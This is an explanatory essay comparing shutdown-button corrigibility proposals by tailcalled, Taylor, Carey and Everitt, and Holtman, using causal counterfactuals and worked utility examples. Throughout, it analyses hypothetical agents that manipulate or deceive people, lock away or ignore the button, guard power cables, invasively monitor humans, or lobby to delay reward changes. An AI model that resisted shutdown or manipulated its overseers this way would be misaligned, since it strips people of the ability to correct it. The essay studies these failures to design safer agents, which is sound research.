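B_s gives the agent a reason to make sure people can stop it if they want to. Suppose a jammed door keeps everyone away from the button. Open work now scores only 0.80, and the agent would do better to press the button itself, which scores 1. If it can free the door with a loss of 0.02 in V, it does better still, scoring 1.78. In general, the agent does best when people are able to press the button but don't have to.

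People can also fail to press the button for ordinary reasons, such as tripping on the way. If one attempt in ten fails, open work scores 0.9 + 0.80 = 1.70. The agent could install a sensor that detects when people want to stop the agent and presses the button for them. If the sensor raises the success rate to 0.99 and lowers V by 0.02, the score rises to 0.99 + 0.78 = 1.77. tailcalled expects an agent that maximises U to build an elaborate system like this and to monitor people closely, perhaps invasively. tailcalled did not consider this a terrible problem, although it would be neater if the agent were less obsessed with its button.

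V_f limits how sensitive such a sensor should be, because pressing the button when nobody wants it pressed interrupts useful work. With false alarms in 2% of cases, the score is 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.78, or about 1.754. A more sensitive sensor that caught 99.9% of real wishes to press the button but raised false alarms 10% of the time would score about 1.701, hardly more than no sensor at all.

The same trade-off can work against people. A commenter objected that if V is large compared with B, the agent has a reason to disable anything that might shut it down before it is sure what people want, since, for example, its camera might have shown a press that never took place. tailcalled accepted that designers would have to balance the sizes of the two utilities against the harm from both kinds of error. An agent that covers its button to prevent accidental presses is doing something useful. If it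 also requires five confirmations for each press, it slows down real attempts, and B_s discourages this only to the extent that the confirmations make people fail or exceed the time limit.

### Protecting the button and keeping people alive

tailcalled rates B_s and V_f as high, medium or low in fourteen scenarios. In one of them, a friendly AI does such good work that people decide nobody should ever stop it, and they destroy the button. V_f is high but B_s is low. In another, the AI explains why it is important that people can stop it, and they keep the button. Both terms are then high.

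The agent therefore has an incentive to influence people's opinions about the button, but no incentive to influence whether they want to press it. If there were a 10% chance that people would remove the button, the agent would give up as much as 0.1 of V to dissuade them. The AI in the scenario persuades people by explaining its reasons, but B_s would reward it equally for deceiving them. Designers could extend the counterfactual to whether people want to keep the button, but then the agent would no longer have a reason to argue for keeping it.

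B_s also gives the agent a reason to keep people alive, because dead people cannot show that they want to stop it. If a plan had a 10% chance of killing everyone who could press the button, B_s would fall by 0.1, and the agent would avoid the plan unless the plan added more than 0.1 to V. The agent would also have a reason to protect people from others who might kill them. But B_s does not measure how well people live, and tailcalled's worst case is an agent that keeps people alive in conditions worse than death.

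tailcalled, in *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, raised a similar worry about another researcher's definition of corrigibility. It measures how much people's behaviour could influence an AI's policy at a later time. An AI that maximised this measure might lock a person in a box with a computer that controls the AI, or it might obey people only if they entered its torture chamber. The definition's author replied that it was meant to capture one part of what corrigibility is and was never a proposal for what an AI should maximise. B_s is more demanding, since people's attempts have to result in a shutdown, but it shares the weakness of rewarding people's control without regard to their welfare.

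Two other scenarios show how narrow this protection is. In each, an unfriendly AI starts turning the world into paperclips, then stops when people press the button. In one, some people die before the shutdown, and tailcalled rates B_s as medium. In the other, the AI's drones carry on after it stops and eventually kill everyone. B_s is still high, because people pressed the button and the AI shut down in time, and V_f is high because V rewards paperclips. A scenario in which a friendly AI serves people well and they never need to stop it gets the same ratings. The term penalises deaths that prevent a press but not those that come after it, because B covers only the agent's own shutdown, not that of anything it has built.

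### Whose wish counts

tailcalled defines the two counterfactuals as "a human tries to press the button" and "no human tries". Taken literally, this means that the AI may operate only if everyone on Earth agrees, which tailcalled calls obviously unrealistic. The designers could instead count only one person, or only people near the AI, although there may be times when nobody is nearby. tailcalled leaves the choice open. Thorstad asks for an agent that obeys shutdown requests in general, whether or not they come through a button, and this definition also leaves open who may make them.

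The designers must also choose when the simulated people want to stop the agent. In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled admits that the original definition of B_s was incomplete, because it matters whether people try to stop the agent immediately or after an hour. The revised version averages B_s over many ways in which people might want to stop the agent, and V_f over many ways in which they might not. Suppose half of the simulated attempts happen on the first day and half on the second, and the agent considers walling off the button overnight. This would reduce the average of B_s to 0.5, so the agent would reject the plan unless it added more than 0.5 to V. If the designers had included only attempts on the first day, the wall would not reduce B_s.

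The argument against manipulation covers only people whose wishes the model fixes. Suppose the model fixes the wishes of the operators but not those of an outsider who can also reach the button. If the outsider reacts to the agent as people did in the original example, open work now scores 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, reassuring the outsider scores 1.741, and a lock that only the operators can open scores 1.75. The agent therefore has the same reasons to manipulate the outsider or lock them out as an agent that maximises V alone.

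This may be what the designers want if the outsider is hostile. Several of tailcalled's scenarios involve aliens who try to switch off a friendly AI so that they can attack humanity. If they succeed, V_f is low, and if the AI destroys the button to stop them, B_s is low. Both terms are high if the AI keeps the aliens away from the button, watches for any sign that humans want to press it, and presses it for them if they do.

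In the next version of this scenario, the aliens realise what the AI is doing and alter people's brains to make them want to press the button. The AI presses it, and tailcalled again rates both terms as high. The proposed agent can recognise a mistaken press, such as when someone falls on the button or aliens force a person to press it, but it has no concept of a mistaken wish. Protecting people's minds from the aliens would take effort and improve neither term, since both are calculated with the wish already fixed. The agent also wouldn't resist a rival company that deceived the operators into wanting a shutdown. The alternative would be an agent that judges which of its operators' wishes are genuine, but such an agent could also dismiss a well-founded wish to stop it.

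## When a counterfactual setting changes nothing

Nate Soares, lead author of *Corrigibility*, wrote in the discussion of *Stop button* that he did not yet understand how the proposal was supposed to work. He imagined two days in the life of an agent that maximises B_s + V_f. On both days the agent assumes that people's wish to stop it counts only if set by fiat, meaning that the wish appears in its calculation without a cause.

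On Monday nobody wants to stop the agent, but after some bad luck it no longer expects to get more than 1 from V. A shutdown is worth 1, so it starts to look attractive. The agent considers frightening people into pressing the button but decides against it, because a wish the agent caused is not one set by fiat. On Tuesday the agent prepares to kill everyone, because V happens to call for that. People notice and want to stop it. The agent locks the doors to the button and shields it, reasoning that this wish doesn't count either, because it was caused by what people saw.

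Soares asked how the agent could have no reason to frighten people on Monday and still have a reason to let them press the button on Tuesday. If the agent ignores a wish to stop it that has ordinary causes, people can't stop it on Tuesday, but if it takes such a wish into account, it seems to have a reason to cause that wish on Monday.

### Why the agent treats the two days differently

tailcalled replied that setting a variable to a value it already has is a no-op, a programmer's word for an instruction that does nothing. On Tuesday people are already trying to press the button. Setting their wish to "yes" leaves the world exactly as it is, including whatever made them want to stop the agent. B_s is then simply B, and B is 0 if people find the doors locked. The agent can't dismiss their wish as one with ordinary causes, because the world in which it evaluates B_s is the actual world, with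 all its causes in place.

On Monday the wish is "no", so setting it to "yes" does change something. B is 0 because nobody stops the agent, but B_s is 1 because people could stop it if they tried. The agent therefore gets the point without frightening anyone. Suppose that, in the running example, the agent's bad luck has halved the value of every way of running. Open work then scores 1 + 0.40 = 1.40 and alarming people scores 1 + 0.39 = 1.39. If the agent alarms people and they try to press the button, B_s describes what actually happens instead of what would have happened. B_s is 1 either way, so the agent scores 0.01 lower by alarming people.

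tailcalled's utility function is a sum, and both terms count every day. Soares asks his question as if the function had two branches, with B applying on some days and V on others. An agent with such a function would care which branch it was in.

### One factual term and one counterfactual term

On any given day, the no-op applies to one of the two terms:

- If people try to press the button, B_s = B, so U = B + V_f.
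- If nobody tries, V_f = V, so U = B_s + V.

One term therefore describes what actually happens, and the other what would have happened. The values for open work and the lock are as follows.

| First action | Do people try? | B | V | B_s | V_f | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work openly | No | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Work openly | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Lock the button away | No | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
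| Lock the button away | Yes | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On a day when nobody tries to stop it, an agent that works openly earns B_s because people could stop it. When people do stop it, V drops from 0.80 to 0, but V_f stays at 0.80 because it describes a day on which nobody tries, so the shutdown does not lower the agent's utility.

On quiet days the two agents look much alike to an observer. B is 0 for both, and V differs by only 0.05, although U differs by 1.05. To find out whether an agent is earning B_s, people have to inspect the button or stage an attempt to press it.

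Averaged over all the days that could occur, the no-op splits B_s into an actual part and a counterfactual part:

E[B_s] = P(try) · E[B | try] + P(no try) · E[B_s | no try].

This formula can test a more cunning version of Soares's Tuesday agent. Suppose people try to press the button exactly when they have seen something alarming, which happens on 20% of days, and the agent can see it too. The agent locks the button away as soon as people have a reason to press it, and otherwise leaves it alone. On alarming days, people try to press the button and fail, so B is 0. On the other days, the simulated wish to press it comes without any visible reason, so the agent leaves the button open and B_s is 1. The average of B_s is 0.80. V_f is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.79, since the agent puts effort into the lock on alarming days even in the version where nobody tries to press the button. The total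 is 1.59, well below the 1.80 for leaving the button open throughout.

The same formula also undervalues precautions that help only in the circumstances that make people press the button. Under intervention, such a precaution can raise B_s by no more than the probability of those circumstances. Suppose people want to stop the agent only when a flood has damaged it, which happens on 1% of days, and the flood also ruins the button's wiring. Every real attempt then fails, but B_s is still 0.99 because the simulated people also press the button on the other 99% of days, when the wiring works. The agent would therefore give up at most 0.01 of V to waterproof the wires. If it conditioned on people trying to press the button, B would always be 0 in those cases and waterproofing could raise it to 1, but conditioning would also let the agent manage the news.

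### The same rule in causal models

Researchers who work with causal models know the no-op as the consistency condition. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), which credits the condition to a 1987 work by Robins, writes it as

(X = x) ⇒ (Y_x = Y),

where Y_x is the value that Y would have if an intervention set X to x. If X already equals x, the intervention leaves Y as it was. For the shutdown button, X is people's wish, x is "yes" and Y is B.

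The proof starts with a set of background conditions that settle everything the model's rules leave to chance. Suppose that under these conditions the rules give the wish the value "yes". If we replace the rule for the wish with a line that sets it to "yes", the old values of all the variables satisfy both the new line and every remaining rule, so they solve the altered model. If causes never run in a circle, a model has only one solution for given background conditions, so the altered model must produce the old values. People and agents react to each other, but this creates no circle as long as the model has separate variables for each moment.

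The agent needs a slightly stronger rule, because it also has to evaluate policies that it hasn't adopted. Galles and Pearl call this rule composition, and *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) gives it as

W_x(u) = w ⇒ Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u),

where u stands for the background conditions. If setting X to x would give W the value w, then setting W to w as well makes no further difference to Y. Consistency is the special case in which nothing is set beforehand. Let X be the agent's policy, W people's wish and Y the variable B. If people would try to press the button under a certain policy, then B_s for that policy equals B for that policy, whether or not the agent ever follows it. In the logical notation of *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011), Galles and Pearl's version is an equivalence, so the agent can work out B_s from B or B from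 B_s.

Galles and Pearl proved in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998) that composition and effectiveness are sound and complete for models without feedback. Effectiveness is the property that a variable set to a value has that value. Soundness means that both properties hold in all such models, and completeness means that every other general truth about their counterfactuals follows from these two.

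Both properties also hold in David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, though Pearl prefers his own account. To decide whether C would be true if A were true, Lewis takes the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true and checks whether C is true in all of them. He assumes that no other world is as similar to ours as ours is to itself, which philosophers call strong centering. If A is already true, the most similar world in which A is true is therefore our own, and nothing changes. A weaker form of centering allows other worlds to tie with ours, and the no-op can then fail. Suppose people try to press the button and succeed, but a world in which they try and trip counts as equally similar. It would no longer be true that they would succeed if they tried.

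How secure the rule is depends on where the counterfactuals come from. Many statisticians take potential outcomes, the results of each possible treatment, as basic quantities and don't derive them from a model. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) explains that consistency is an assumption in that approach, but a theorem for counterfactuals calculated by intervening in a causal model. tailcalled's agent calculates them the second way, so the theorem guarantees the no-op in the agent's simulation, but not for the actual button. If a wire has come loose and the agent's model doesn't include this, the agent calculates that B_s is 1 when people press the button, even though nothing happens.

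The theorem also requires a true intervention, which replaces only the rule for the wish and leaves the background conditions unchanged. tailcalled's practical suggestions depart from this in several ways.

### Drawing chance events again

The proof treats chance events as background conditions and holds them fixed. But tailcalled's agent averages the results of many runs of its model, and each run draws the chance events again.

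*Distribution-consistency Structural Causal Models* (2024) argues that the strict rule may be too strong. It gives the example of someone who scores highly on a test. Under the strict rule, they would score just as highly if they took it again, even if luck contributed a lot to the first score. The paper instead treats the counterfactual score as random and requires only that it match the observed score in distribution.

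Suppose one in ten attempts to press the button fails because someone trips. When this happens, B is 0. B_s is also 0 if luck is held fixed, but 0.9 if luck is drawn again. The difference has little effect on what the agent does, because before it knows whether someone will trip, it expects 0.9 under both methods and so ranks its policies the same way.

### Stand-ins for real people

tailcalled's proposal to exchange the agent's model of people for another model is harder to reconcile with the no-op. For a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares, tailcalled suggested modelling a person as someone who maximises a reward function but often acts at random. The exchange would give this simulated person a reward for pressing the button, or a penalty for pressing it.

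If the real operator already wants to press the button, the exchange still replaces her. Suppose she walks with a stick and reaches the button within B's time limit in only half her attempts, while the stand-in always reaches it in time. B_s is then 1, although B averages 0.5 when she tries. The agent has no reason to move the button closer to her or to wait for her.

V_f can go wrong in the same way. If real people never press the button by accident, but the stand-in acts at random often enough to press it in 5% of runs, V_f for open work drops from 0.80 to 0.76. A cover that stops these stray presses but itself lowers V_f by 0.02 would bring it to 0.78, so the agent builds one, even though the accidental presses happen only in its model.

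### Several ways of wanting to press

A dispute in medical statistics bears on what counts as the same wish. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, Pearl responds to Cole and Frangakis and to VanderWeele, who had concluded that consistency is an assumption that rules out side effects of a treatment. For example, a drug might work differently when a nurse gives it than when a patient takes it at home, so "took the drug" covers two treatments. Pearl argues that the rule is a theorem and needs no change even if versions of a treatment have side effects, and that researchers should include those side effects in the causal model.

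"People try to press the button" also covers different versions. Suppose people can press the button by hand or use a remote control that doesn't work. If the model simulates each in half of the runs, B_s is 0.5 every day. But B is 1 on days when people press by hand and 0 when they use the remote control, so B_s never equals B. Following Pearl's advice, the designers could give the variable three values: no attempt, an attempt by hand and an attempt by remote control. Setting the variable to the value it already has would then change nothing again. The designers would still have to decide which value to use for "if people tried".

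One option is to leave real attempts as they are and simulate a mixture only on days when nobody tries. This preserves B_s = B, but it gives the agent a reason to manipulate people. Suppose people always make real attempts by hand. After open work, they try with probability 0.2, so B_s averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. After alarm, they try with probability 0.9, so B_s averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Open work scores 1.40 in total and alarm scores 1.73, so the agent alarms people.

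If the model instead simulates the same mixture every day, regardless of what people actually do, B_s is 0.5 after both actions, and open work scores higher, 1.30 to 1.28. tailcalled's revised proposal works this way, because it averages over many ways of wanting to stop the agent. It gives up the exact equality between B_s and B, but the agent again gains nothing by influencing whether people want to stop it. That seems the better choice, provided the designers include the ways people will actually try to stop the agent. A way that makes up a tenth of the simulated attempts is worth only 0.1 to the agent, even if it is the only one people use.

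### Trying now and ever trying

Whether people want to press the button can also change over time. tailcalled began drafting the post with definitions based on whether a human "ever" tries to press the button, but cut the word because it needed too much explanation. In the exchange with Soares, tailcalled returned to it, saying that B_s should cover any sequence of wishes in which someone tries at some point, and V_f only the sequence in which nobody ever does.

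Whether the setting changes nothing depends on timing. In the earlier example, the agent walls off its button overnight, and its model simulates attempts only on the first day. If real people leave the button alone on Monday and try to press it on Tuesday, B is 0 but B_s is 1. The agent then locks people out on Tuesday and loses nothing, as in Soares's scene. The setting matches people's real wish on Tuesday, which was "yes", but it also changes their wish on Monday from "no" to "yes". To change nothing, the model would have to set the wish to "no" on Monday and "yes" on Tuesday.

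A commenter expected the agent to destroy the button once it was confident that people didn't want to shut it down. tailcalled agreed that this would be a problem if the simulated runs covered a very long time. In the example, all the simulated attempts come on Monday, so if Monday passes without one, the agent can remove the button without lowering B_s. Including attempts that come after a long quiet period, when the agent has had plenty of time to become confident, guards against this.

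If V_f is calculated as though nobody ever tries to stop the agent, it equals V only in a history where nobody tries. Suppose each day of running is worth 0.40 and people stop the agent at the start of Tuesday. V is then 0.40, for Monday alone, and V_f is 0.80, for Monday and Tuesday. On Monday evening the agent can't know whether V_f will describe the actual world, but this doesn't affect its choice of policy because it counts V_f in full either way.

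### Choosing an action or choosing a policy

Another commenter worried that when the agent evaluates V_f, it will assume nobody has pressed the button even after someone has. The no-op doesn't fix this, because it makes B_s factual when people are trying but leaves V_f counterfactual. The agent's next action depends on whether it compares single actions or whole policies.

Suppose the agent has been working openly, sees people approach the button, and can either stop or carry on.

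| Choice | B_s | V_f | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop regardless | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Carry on regardless | 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Stop only if people try | 1 | 0.80 | 1.8 |

The agent takes the same action in both simulated worlds. If it stops, it also stops in the world where nobody tries to stop it, so V_f is 0. If it carries on, it also carries on in the world where people want it to stop, so B_s is 0. Stopping scores 1.0 and carrying on scores 0.8, so the agent shuts down whether or not anyone is trying to stop it. If carrying on were worth 1.2, it would never stop, however many people were trying to make it.

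A policy can respond differently in the two worlds. "Stop only if people try" earns both terms, so even if carrying on is worth 1.2, it scores 2.2, against 1.2 for always carrying on. For this reason, tailcalled specified that the agent should maximise E[U | do(policy)] rather than E[U | do(action)]. When people press the button, such an agent treats the press as an observation and follows its policy of stopping, rather than concluding that nobody has pressed it.

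This works only if the agent evaluates its policy while the two worlds can still look different to it. While people are on their way to the button, setting their wish to "no" makes the simulated people turn back. Once they have pressed the button, the same setting doesn't undo the press. The agent then sees a pressed button in both worlds and must respond the same way in both, so it compares 1.0 for stopping with 0.8 for carrying on. If carrying on is worth 1.2 instead, an agent that recalculates at this point ignores the press. The designers would therefore need to have the agent choose a policy before anyone presses the button and keep to it afterwards.

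tailcalled also saw some advantages in an agent that chooses actions. It would always prepare for both possibilities, so it would never decide that nobody wanted to stop it and destroy the button on those grounds. In the example with the wall, an agent that recalculates on Monday night would set the wish to "yes" from that moment on, find that the wall reduces B_s to 0, and leave the button accessible. But it would also ignore people's actual wish when deciding whether to stop, which defeats the purpose of the button. tailcalled hoped that some hybrid would combine the advantages of both and sketched one that rewards the agent, moment by moment, for B_s plus the current contribution to V_f. The drawback, in tailcalled's view, was that this agent might not respect attempts to press the button that already lay in the past.

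### Incentives come from comparing policies

The no-op gives the value of one term in one kind of world. An incentive depends on how the whole utility function ranks policies, and the no-op holds even for functions that rank them very badly. For example, let V_s be V evaluated as if people tried to press the button. When people actually are trying, V_s equals V, by the same theorem. An agent that maximises V_s gets 0 from working openly, because people stop it, and 0.75 from locking the button away, so it locks the button away.

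tailcalled's agent behaves better because its utility includes B_s, and because neither of its terms depends on its influence over people's wish. The no-op adds that when real people try to press the button, locking them out costs the agent a point that it would otherwise have earned. If V were so large that preventing accidental presses mattered more than this point, the agent would still lock people out on Tuesday, even though B_s was exactly equal to B.

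## Setting the button or setting the human's wish

tailcalled's proposal sets people's wish to stop the agent. Other proposals set the position of the button, the request that people make, or the reward function the agent plans with. Most of these variables lie along one chain of causes. What people see affects whether they want the agent stopped. If they do, they try the button, their attempt moves it, the button sends a signal, and the signal shuts the agent down.

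Setting one variable cuts it off from everything earlier in the chain and leaves everything later intact, so the agent gains nothing by interfering with the earlier links or by keeping them working. If its utility function rewards a shutdown at the end of the chain, it has a reason to keep the later links working.

### A die that sometimes works the button

Jessica Taylor, who had worked with Chris Olah on ignoring effects through one channel, found a way to imitate an intervention on the button with an ordinary random event. Suppose people can press the button only at a particular time t. A hidden device rolls a three-sided die, X, with these results:

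- With a very small probability ε, X = a, and an invisible mechanism keeps the button from going down, however hard anyone pushes.
- With the same probability ε, X = b, and the mechanism pushes the button down by itself.
- With probability 1 − 2ε, the mechanism does nothing and the button works normally.

The agent can see whether the button goes down but not how the die landed. Its utility function is

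U = q · [X = a] · V + (1 − q) · [X = b] · B,

where a square bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Taylor allows any two utility functions here, one for each state of the button. Everything that happens while the button works normally is worth nothing to the agent, although that is nearly always the situation it is in.

Nothing the agent does can affect the die, and the die reveals nothing about people or luck. Conditioning on X = a therefore gives the same expectations as an intervention that holds the button up, and conditioning on X = b gives the same expectations as one that holds it down. The expected utility of a policy π is

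E[U; π] = ε · (q · E[V | do(not pressed), π] + (1 − q) · E[B | do(pressed), π]).

The factor ε is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect their ranking. With q = ½, the agent ranks policies by E[V | do(not pressed)] + E[B | do(pressed)], which is tailcalled's sum with the button in place of the wish. Setting q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference. Matching the weights to the actual chance of a press gives Taylor and Olah's method.

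If the agent sees the button go down, its choice matters only if X = b, where its utility is B, so it shuts down. If the button stays up, its choice matters only if X = a, so it works on V. Before time t, it has no reason to push the button, because pushing has no effect if X = a and the button goes down anyway if X = b. For the same reason, it gains nothing by stopping people from pushing.

Until time t, the agent also behaves as though the button had a 50% chance of being pressed, however unlikely people are to press it. Suppose that V rewards paperclips and the second utility function rewards staples instead of a shutdown. Buying a paperclip machine now yields 1 if the button isn't pressed and 0 if it is, and buying a staple machine does the reverse. Keeping the money until time t yields 0.9 either way, because prices will have risen. Each machine averages 0.5, so the agent keeps the money.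 If people press the button only 1% of the time, an agent that used the actual probability would buy the paperclip machine at once and expect 0.99. Taylor therefore predicts that her agent will gather resources before time t and put off important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed.

With a shutdown button, this caution is partly welcome. If the agent could start a process that raised V to 0.95 but kept it running after a press, the process would score 0.95, far below the 1.80 for open work. Gathering resources is less welcome in an agent whose V may be unsafe.

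### How each agent treats its button

The scores below assume that, in the running example, pressing the button takes the agent no effort and the agent works openly if the button fails to go down.

| First action | Setting the button | Setting the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Work openly | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Reassure people | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Alarm people | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Press the button itself | 1.80 | 1.00 |
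| Lock the button away | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Neither agent gains by reassuring or alarming people, but their incentives around the button differ. If the counterfactual sets the human's wish, the agent loses heavily by pressing the button or locking it away. If the counterfactual sets the button, the agent's own press does nothing in the world where V counts, so pressing scores the same as open work, even though in the real world the agent would shut itself down and achieve nothing. Locking the button away scores 0.05 less than open work only because it takes effort, and a lock that took no effort would score the same.

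When scores are this close, a small convenience can determine what the agent does. The forum post *stop buttons and causal graphs* independently arrives at the same design, in which the agent's model cuts the button off from its causes and treats it as pressed with probability one half. The post notes that such an agent won't go out of its way to press or break the button, but may step on a button lying on the floor. Suppose walking around it lowers V by 0.01. With the button set, stepping on it scores 1.80 and walking around it scores 1.79, so the agent steps on it and shuts down. With the wish set, stepping on it scores only 1.00.

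The same post describes a fault that the agent does repair. A robot has to fill a cauldron, but a circuit breaker between the button and the robot is broken, so pressing the button would have no effect. A robot that is certain nobody will press the button gains nothing from repairing the breaker, but one that assigns a 50% probability to a press will repair it. In the running example, open work with a broken breaker scores 0.80, because B is 0 even when the button is down. A repair that lowers V by 0.02 raises the total to 1.78.

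The breaker comes after the button in the chain, but a door that keeps people away from the button comes before it. An agent with the wish set would free a jammed door. With the button set, freeing the door lowers the score from 1.80 to 1.78, so the agent leaves it jammed. Similarly, if a quarter of the people who want to stop the agent don't know where the button is, B_s is 0.75, and an agent with the wish set would give up to 0.25 of V to tell them, while an agent with the button set has no such incentive.

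An agent with the button set would also do nothing to prevent accidental presses. It evaluates V as though the button stays up whatever falls on it, so a protective cover would only use up resources. An agent with the wish set would use resources to add a cover that stops things from falling on the button but that people can still lift.

### When the button fails and people resist

Taylor found two faults in her construction. First, the agent makes bad bets because it treats the button press as unrelated to what people intend. The second fault, which she credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns what people do when the button fails.

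If X = a, the button won't go down when people push it. They may then try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs in Taylor's example. Their resistance lowers V in exactly the worlds where the agent cares about V, so the agent prefers a policy that prevents it, for instance by manipulating people psychologically.

Suppose that people whose button has failed try to stop the agent by other means. They succeed half the time, and success reduces V to 0. People want to stop the agent with probability 0.2 after open work, so V averages 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. After reassurance the probability is 0.05, and V averages 0.975 × 0.78, or about 0.761. Adding 1 for B gives 1.72 for open work and about 1.761 for reassurance. The agent therefore reassures people, as would an agent that maximised V alone and had no lock. Both agents choose reassurance whenever the other means succeed more than about 17%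 of the time.

Making the die less likely to interfere doesn't help, because ε scales every policy's expected utility equally. Even if the button failed once in a billion times, the agent would plan for that case as carefully as if it were common. The agent also can't see the die, so if it calms people in advance, it does so even in worlds where the button works, making people there less likely to press it. An agent that could calm people after the failure might wait until then, but nothing in its utility function makes it prefer to wait.

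Taylor considers telling people not to resist if the button fails, but calls this brittle and unrealistic. It would also leave them without a fallback if a real button broke. She attributes both faults to the agent ignoring nearly all the actual probability, which gives it strange expectations about how button presses relate to what people want. She would prefer a form of utility indifference that avoids causal counterfactuals, but was unsure whether one exists.

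Ordinary conditioning gives the agent no motive to prevent resistance. If the agent hasn't interfered with the button, people who haven't pressed it mostly didn't want to, so they have no reason to resist with bombs. Working openly therefore still scores higher than reassuring people. But conditioning also lets the agent "manage the news" by influencing which circumstances lead to a press. Setting the button prevents this by breaking the link between the press and its causes, but it also produces a world in which people push a button that doesn't respond.

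### Trying to press and wanting the agent stopped

Setting people's wish to press the button doesn't change how the button responds to a press. If the simulated people try to press it, it goes down, and if they don't, they never find out whether it works, so a failed press never provokes them. Whether they resist anyway depends on which variable the designers set, and *Stop button* describes that variable in two ways. Its definition of the two utility terms refers to a human who "tries to press" the button, while its explanation of the causal model refers to one who "wants to press" it.

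Suppose the model sets only whether people try the button. In the V_f calculation, nobody tries it, but people who have seen something alarming still want the agent stopped and may cut its power or call the army instead. If they do this as often and as successfully as people whose button has failed, the scores are the same as in Taylor's construction. If the model instead sets whether people want the agent stopped by any means, V_f no longer includes this resistance.

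| What the model sets | Work openly | Reassure people |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the button | 1.72 | 1.761 |
| Whether people try to press it | 1.72 | 1.761 |
| Whether people want the agent stopped | 1.80 | 1.78 |

Setting the broader wish therefore solves Taylor's second problem, at least for resistance that comes from that wish. People with no wish to stop the agent might still compete with it for electricity, and the agent would then have an ordinary reason to influence them.

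The broader wish also changes B_s. Some people who want the agent stopped will pull out its power cable instead of pressing the button. B counts only a shutdown that follows a press, so if three in ten choose the cable, B_s falls to 0.7. The agent could bring it back to 1 by guarding the cable, forcing everyone to use the button. This would leave people with no alternative if the button broke, and they might well regard it as resistance. A better definition of B would count any shutdown people cause.

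Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give Taylor's method a formal version that sets people's request. They call it causal indifference. Let H = 0 mean that people request a shutdown and H = 1 that they don't. The agent maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)],

where Rᴺ is its ordinary reward and Rˢ is a penalty of k if it fails to shut down. A request is close to an attempt to press the button, so the same concern applies. If people make no request but still want the agent stopped, they may resist in other ways.

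Carey and Everitt's main result about this agent is a proof that, for some k, three conditions hold. The agent is obedient, meaning that it always shuts down when the model sets the request to "shut down". People are vigilant, meaning that they request a shutdown whenever they would expect to be worse off letting the agent continue. The agent is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not leave people below a neutral level of welfare, which prevents it from making itself indispensable. The proof assumes that some obedient policy exists and that, for large k, the agent's indifference already leaves people vigilant and the agent cautious.

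The proof does establish obedience, by making k very large. It requires k to exceed twice the best achievable Rᴺ divided by the chance that a policy disobeys. With a best V of 0.80 and a policy that disobeys one time in a hundred, k has to be more than 160. This addresses the worry that a large V could outweigh B. However, an agent that loses 160 points for a failed shutdown will also devote a lot of resources to small improvements in reliability, for example through the elaborate monitoring that tailcalled expected.

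A counterexample from the same paper shows that the assumption about vigilance can fail. In it, a person wants a shutdown half the time and asks for one exactly when they want it, unless the agent has manipulated them, in which case they may fail to ask. Manipulation raises the agent's ordinary reward, so the agent manipulates the person and then obeys whatever they request. The person's average utility is −¼, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. Utility indifference produces the same policy.

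Setting the wish wouldn't prevent this manipulation either, because the agent gains from it directly, not through its effect on the request. Carey and Everitt propose making obedience, vigilance and caution explicit constraints on the agent's choice of policy. They acknowledge that two of the three depend on people's true utility function. Designers who could write that function down would have much less need for a shutdown button.

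### Changing the agent's values

Armstrong's methods compensate the agent for a shutdown, which changes what it values without changing the button or people's wishes. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends this approach to a terminal through which people can replace the agent's reward function as often as they like, including with one designed to make it stop.

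When people replace an agent's reward function, a balancing term compensates the agent for the change, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's scheme for switching between two rewards. Holtman proves that, until people replace it, the agent acts as if its current reward function will last forever.

He illustrates this with a simulated car factory. The agent can make ten cars per time step and begins with a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth action, people normally switch it to a function that penalises petrol cars. The agent can delay the switch by making nine petrol cars instead of ten and spending the rest of its resources on lobbying. It loses 2 points by making one car fewer but gains 10 for each step of delay, because ten petrol cars earn 20 under the old function and ten electric cars earn 10 under the new one. Without the balancing term, the agent lobbies,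 and if its lobbying is effective enough, people never make the switch. The agent never lobbies when the term is included, however effective lobbying would be.

The balancing term doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the terminal working, because the agent plans as though its reward function will last forever and so has no use for a device that changes it.

### Changing the world the agent plans in

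*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gets similar behaviour by changing the world in which the agent plans. The agent learns about the real world as usual and uses what it has learned to build a model that is deliberately wrong in one respect. It then finds the action that works best in this planning world and performs it in the real one.

For a stop button, the planning world leaves out the mechanism that stops the agent, so people there can press the button but the agent keeps running. In the real world, a separate rule makes the agent do nothing once someone has pressed the button. This design cuts the chain's link between the button and the shutdown, and it has no term for B. Open work and pressing the button both score 0.80, and the lock scores 0.75. The agent would not repair the broken circuit breaker, because a working button has no effect in the planning world.

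The version with a terminal holds the reward function constant instead. Holtman first describes an agent without this protection, which can make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to give itself a reward function that returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per time step. It chooses the terminal, and it would fight people for access even with a 1% chance of winning. The safer agent plans as if the initial reward function will always apply, whatever anyone enters later. Under that assumption, using the terminal gives a reward of 0 in the first step and nothing extra afterwards, so the agent makes paperclips.

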